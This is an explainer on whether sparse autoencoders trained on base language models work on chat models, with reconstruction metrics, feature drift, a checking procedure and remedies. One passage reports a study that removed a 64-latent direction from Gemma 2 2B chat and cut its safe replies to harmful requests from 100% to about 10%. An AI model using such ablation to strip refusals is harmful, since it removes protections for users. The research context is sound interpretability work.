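Autoencoders trained on base models often work on chat models, at least by the usual measures. For Mistral 7B, an autoencoder trained on the base model's residual stream recovers 98.85% of the loss on the chat model, but it explains only 60.9% of the variance, compared with 69.2% for an autoencoder trained on the chat model.

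The loss figure looks good partly because setting the activations to zero raises the chat model's loss from 1.70 to 10.37. Using the reconstruction instead raises the loss by only about 0.10. The model therefore predicts ordinary text almost as well as before, even though the reconstruction misses 39% of the variance. These figures exclude a few tokens with unusually long activation vectors, which the base autoencoder reconstructed very badly.

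He and colleagues tested their autoencoders on 4,000 conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found no significant decline in performance except in the last layer. For one autoencoder at layer 15, the reconstruction raised the chat model's loss by 0.090, compared with 0.162 for the base model on its own test text. They caution that the smaller increase may not mean the autoencoder suits the chat model better, because predictions in conversations may be less sensitive to errors. The test covered only the residual stream, so it is weak evidence about MLP outputs.

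Autoencoders trained on a base model can also fail on its fine-tuned versions. Those for the first-generation Gemma 2B do not work on its chat version, whose weights are unusually different from the base model's. The blog post *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports that a Gemma 2B autoencoder also did badly on a version fine-tuned to write Python code. A Mistral 7B autoencoder did reasonably well on a version fine-tuned for mathematics.

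The average cosine similarity between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models was 0.67 for Gemma and 0.96 for Mistral. This similarity takes little compute to calculate, so it is a useful first check. The Gemma model had gone through instruction tuning before the training on code, so the comparison doesn't show that Mistral tolerates fine-tuning better. Some individual Gemma latents seemed to transfer despite the poor overall scores.

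### Feature drift

Similar activations explain only part of the successful transfer. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the base versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and measured the effects of the text and the model separately. Switching from web text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, more than the further 2% to 3% added by switching from the base to the chat model. The Qwen autoencoders lost very little in either step, which the researchers attribute to the many conversations in the Qwen base models' training data.

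They then ran the base and chat models on the same web text and looked at tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. The base autoencoders still captured much of what was specific to the chat model, but many of the active latents differed between the two models. The number of latents active in both models, divided by the number active in at least one, was between 0.1 and 0.5. If 100 latents are active in each model, this means they share only 18 to 67. The TopK rule may explain some of this difference, since a small change in the activations can replace one latent with a similar one.

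Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active, which they call feature drift. Their best evidence comes from Gemma 2 2B, whose chat version refuses harmful requests. They selected the 64 latents whose activation in the chat model was most specific to such requests and combined them into one direction. Removing this direction from the chat model reduced the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. They also selected 64 latents in the same way from the base model's activations. Only five of these were in the first set, and removing the resulting direction reduced the share only to about 70%.

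A latent associated with correct answers in the base model may therefore not be associated with them in the chat model, even if the autoencoder reconstructs both models' activations well. Tahimic and Cheng report that their code-correctness features persisted after instruction tuning, but code is only one kind of task. It is safer to select latents using the chat model's own activations and to check what each latent responds to there, since descriptions based on the base model may no longer be accurate.

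### Why averages can hide the token that matters

An exam prompt may have 200 tokens, but a study of correct answers may use only the last one. Suppose an autoencoder fails to explain 20% of the variance on the first 199 tokens and 90% on the last, and all tokens contribute equally to the total variance. The average unexplained variance is then 20.35%, so the failure on the last token barely changes the average.

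The last token of a chat prompt is also likely to be unusual. It often belongs to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, which hardly ever occur in web text. It can also be a newline. In the chat version of Mistral 7B, about 0.2% of tokens had activation vectors so long that the base autoencoder could not reconstruct them. Almost half of these tokens were newlines, and most of the others were the marker at the beginning of the text.

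*Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with FAST, a method for training sparse autoencoders on chat models. Researchers usually join training texts together and cut the result into blocks of equal length. A block can therefore contain the end of one text and the beginning of another, and the model's attention layers carry information from the first text into the second. With FAST, the model processes one conversation at a time in its own chat format, so unrelated texts cannot interfere.

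The researchers compared FAST with training on blocks of general text and on blocks of conversations, using about 41 million tokens each time. For one autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the squared error on chat markers was 23 times as large with general text as with FAST, but 1.8 times as large with blocks of conversations. In this case, most of FAST's improvement over general text came from training on conversations rather than from keeping each conversation whole.

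Keeping conversations whole mattered more for an autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the same maximum length of 2,048 tokens, training on blocks of conversations instead of whole ones made the squared error 1.5 times as large over all tokens and 5.9 times as large on chat markers. FAST, which trains on whole conversations, also produced more interpretable latents. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GPT-4o gave one of its two highest ratings to 21.1% of latents from FAST, 10.2% of those from blocks of conversations and 7.0% of those from blocks of general text.

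These results suggest that public autoencoders trained on web text will perform worst on chat markers. But Li and colleagues trained their autoencoders on about 1% as many tokens as were used for the smallest Gemma Scope ones, and the differences might shrink with longer training. They also studied only the residual stream.

Very long activation vectors can distort the explained variance as well. In the middle layers of ten models, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. The cause is massive activations, which are huge values in a few entries of the vector on a few tokens. If this direction's share of the variance is w and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

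total unexplained share ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of everything else

For Qwen-2.5-7B, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. An autoencoder that explains nearly all the variance may therefore still miss much of what distinguishes one question from another. For the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders they checked, the unexplained share of variance was about 2.1 times as large outside the main direction as it was overall.

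The same direction can mislead a search for important latents. When Delisle and Tan ablated latents in GPT-2, 47 of the 50 whose removal did the most damage had no match in an autoencoder trained from another seed. Many of these latents together reconstructed the main direction, and each training run divided that direction among its latents differently.

Leaving out the first token sometimes solves the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduces the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%, so one has to remove the direction itself before calculating the explained variance.

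### How to check an autoencoder

The following procedure changes one thing at a time, so that a drop in quality can be traced to its cause:

1. Look up the model, layer, site and scaling in the release's documentation.
2. Run the release's own model on ordinary text, and compare L0, explained variance and loss recovered with the published figures.
3. Repeat the measurements on the same text with the model under study.
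4. Repeat them on the exam prompts, using only the token positions that the study will use.
5. Compare the results for correct and incorrect answers.
6. Replace the activations with their reconstructions while the model answers the questions.

The documentation may not show which site is right. Many researchers load autoencoders with SAELens, a software library that gives each autoencoder an ID. The ID often names the reading site, but not always, according to the instructions in Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*.

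A wrong site or scale should usually show up in the second step. The average number of active latents may be 5 or 500 when it should be 50. The explained variance may even be negative, which means the reconstruction is worse than always using the average activation. Trying all sites of the same width, including those in neighbouring layers, also helps because the right one should fit best.

Published figures for explained variance may use a different formula, however. He and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared length of the activations, while the usual formula divides it by the activations' variation around their average. Suppose the squared error is 10, the variation around the average is 40 and the squared length of the average activation is 60. The squared length of the activations is then 40 + 60 = 100, so He and colleagues' formula gives 1 − 10/100 = 0.9, while the usual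 one gives 1 − 10/40 = 0.75.

The fifth step is needed because an autoencoder that works worse on wrong answers can create a false association between a latent and correctness. Suppose a feature is present on half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so it is unrelated to correctness. If the autoencoder detects it 90% of the time on right answers but only 60% on wrong ones, the latent is active on 45% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. With 700 right and 300 wrong answers, the t-statistic would be about 4.6. To test for this, researchers can check whether the size of the reconstruction error alone predicts correctness. If it does, they should compare right and wrong answers with similar errors.

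The last step should include a count of changed answers as well as accuracy. If the reconstruction makes 60 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, accuracy on 1,000 questions falls by only one percentage point, although at least 110 answers have changed. The loss should also be measured on the answer token alone, because the rest of the prompt contains many tokens that are easy to predict.

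### A formal certificate

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a more formal test of whether a reconstruction preserves a model's predictions. They replace one layer's activations with the reconstruction and use the result to calculate an upper limit on the original model's loss. For Llama 3 8B and a very large sample, this limit is

loss with the reconstruction + average change in loss + 16.97 × share of new texts that use unfamiliar latents

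where unfamiliar latents are those that were never active on an earlier set of texts. A layer passes if the limit is below 16.97 bits, the loss from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. For layer 30, the limit is 6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05, or about 7.2 bits, so the layer passes. For layer 16, it is 10.72 + 5.45 + 0.88, or about 17.05 bits, so the layer fails however many texts one uses. Layers 4, 8 and 12 fail by more.

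Passing this test is only weak evidence that an autoencoder is good enough for studying correct answers. Layer 20 passes, but with its reconstruction, the model's most likely next token was the same as the original model's only 36% of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also stress that the test doesn't assess whether individual features are interpretable or have causal effects.

The failures may partly reflect how the autoencoders were run. Only the 64 largest latents were kept on each token, although some of the autoencoders were trained with a different rule. The reconstruction at layer 16 raised the loss by more than 5 bits, whereas He and colleagues measured an increase of 0.162 nats (about 0.2 bits) for one of their own autoencoders in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. A gap this large is a good reason to check the site, scaling and sparsity rule before blaming the autoencoder.

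### What to do about a mismatch

The most reliable remedy is to study a model that has a matching public sparse autoencoder. For the MLP layers of a chat model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models are the obvious choice. Someone who wants to use Llama Scope can study the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which can answer multiple-choice questions if the prompt includes a few solved examples. However, the results may not carry over to the model the researcher originally wanted to study.

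If the model can't be changed, further training on the chat model's activations can adapt a base autoencoder to it. For the chat version of Mistral 7B, 5 million tokens of further training brought a base autoencoder close to the quality of one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. It also learned to reconstruct the unusually long vectors. A thousand exam questions of 200 tokens each provide only 200,000 tokens, so most of the text would have to come from other conversations, preferably in the same chat format. It is unclear whether the adapted latents are still as easy to interpret, so their descriptions need to be checked again.

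Training a new autoencoder takes more data but avoids any dependence on the base model. Galichin and colleagues trained autoencoders on chat models using only 500 million tokens, and these still beat the transferred base autoencoders, which had been trained on 2 billion, in every setting. Storing a 4,096-entry vector for each of 500 million tokens would take about 4 terabytes at two bytes per entry. Li and colleagues avoid this by keeping only a limited number of activations at a time and replacing them during training.

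Model stitching offers a way to convert an autoencoder for one model into an autoencoder for another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues learn two affine maps, each of which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. One map, with matrix P_down, turns the larger model's activations into approximations of the smaller model's. The other, with matrix P_up, does the reverse. The smaller model's autoencoder can then work on the larger model if its encoder and decoder matrices become

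W_e′ = W_e P_down and W_d′ = P_up W_d

with matching changes to the biases. The converted autoencoder is not very good without further training. Between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, it left up to 42% of the variance unexplained. One reason is that its decoder directions span no more dimensions than the smaller model's residual stream has.

A converted autoencoder is more useful as a starting point for training. In an experiment with two small Pythia models, starting from one saved 30% to 50% of the compute needed to reach a high explained variance. The researchers tested only pairs of different sizes from the same model family, and only the residual stream. For the base and chat versions of one model, training the base autoencoder further is therefore the better-tested option.

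Factorising one's own activations with semi-NMF avoids the mismatch, because the features are fitted to activations from the exact model, site and prompts under study. Semi-NMF also works on hidden activations, for which the releases above have no autoencoders. However, it produces only a small number of features, they have no ready-made descriptions, and nobody has shown that they predict correct answers.

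Linear probes and individual neurons don't require a matching autoencoder either, so they are useful baselines whichever remedy one chooses. If a probe on the raw activations predicts correct answers well and the latents of a public autoencoder do not, the mismatch may be the reason, but latents often predict worse than probes even when the autoencoder matches the model. Repeating the comparison on the model the autoencoder was trained on can help distinguish these explanations.
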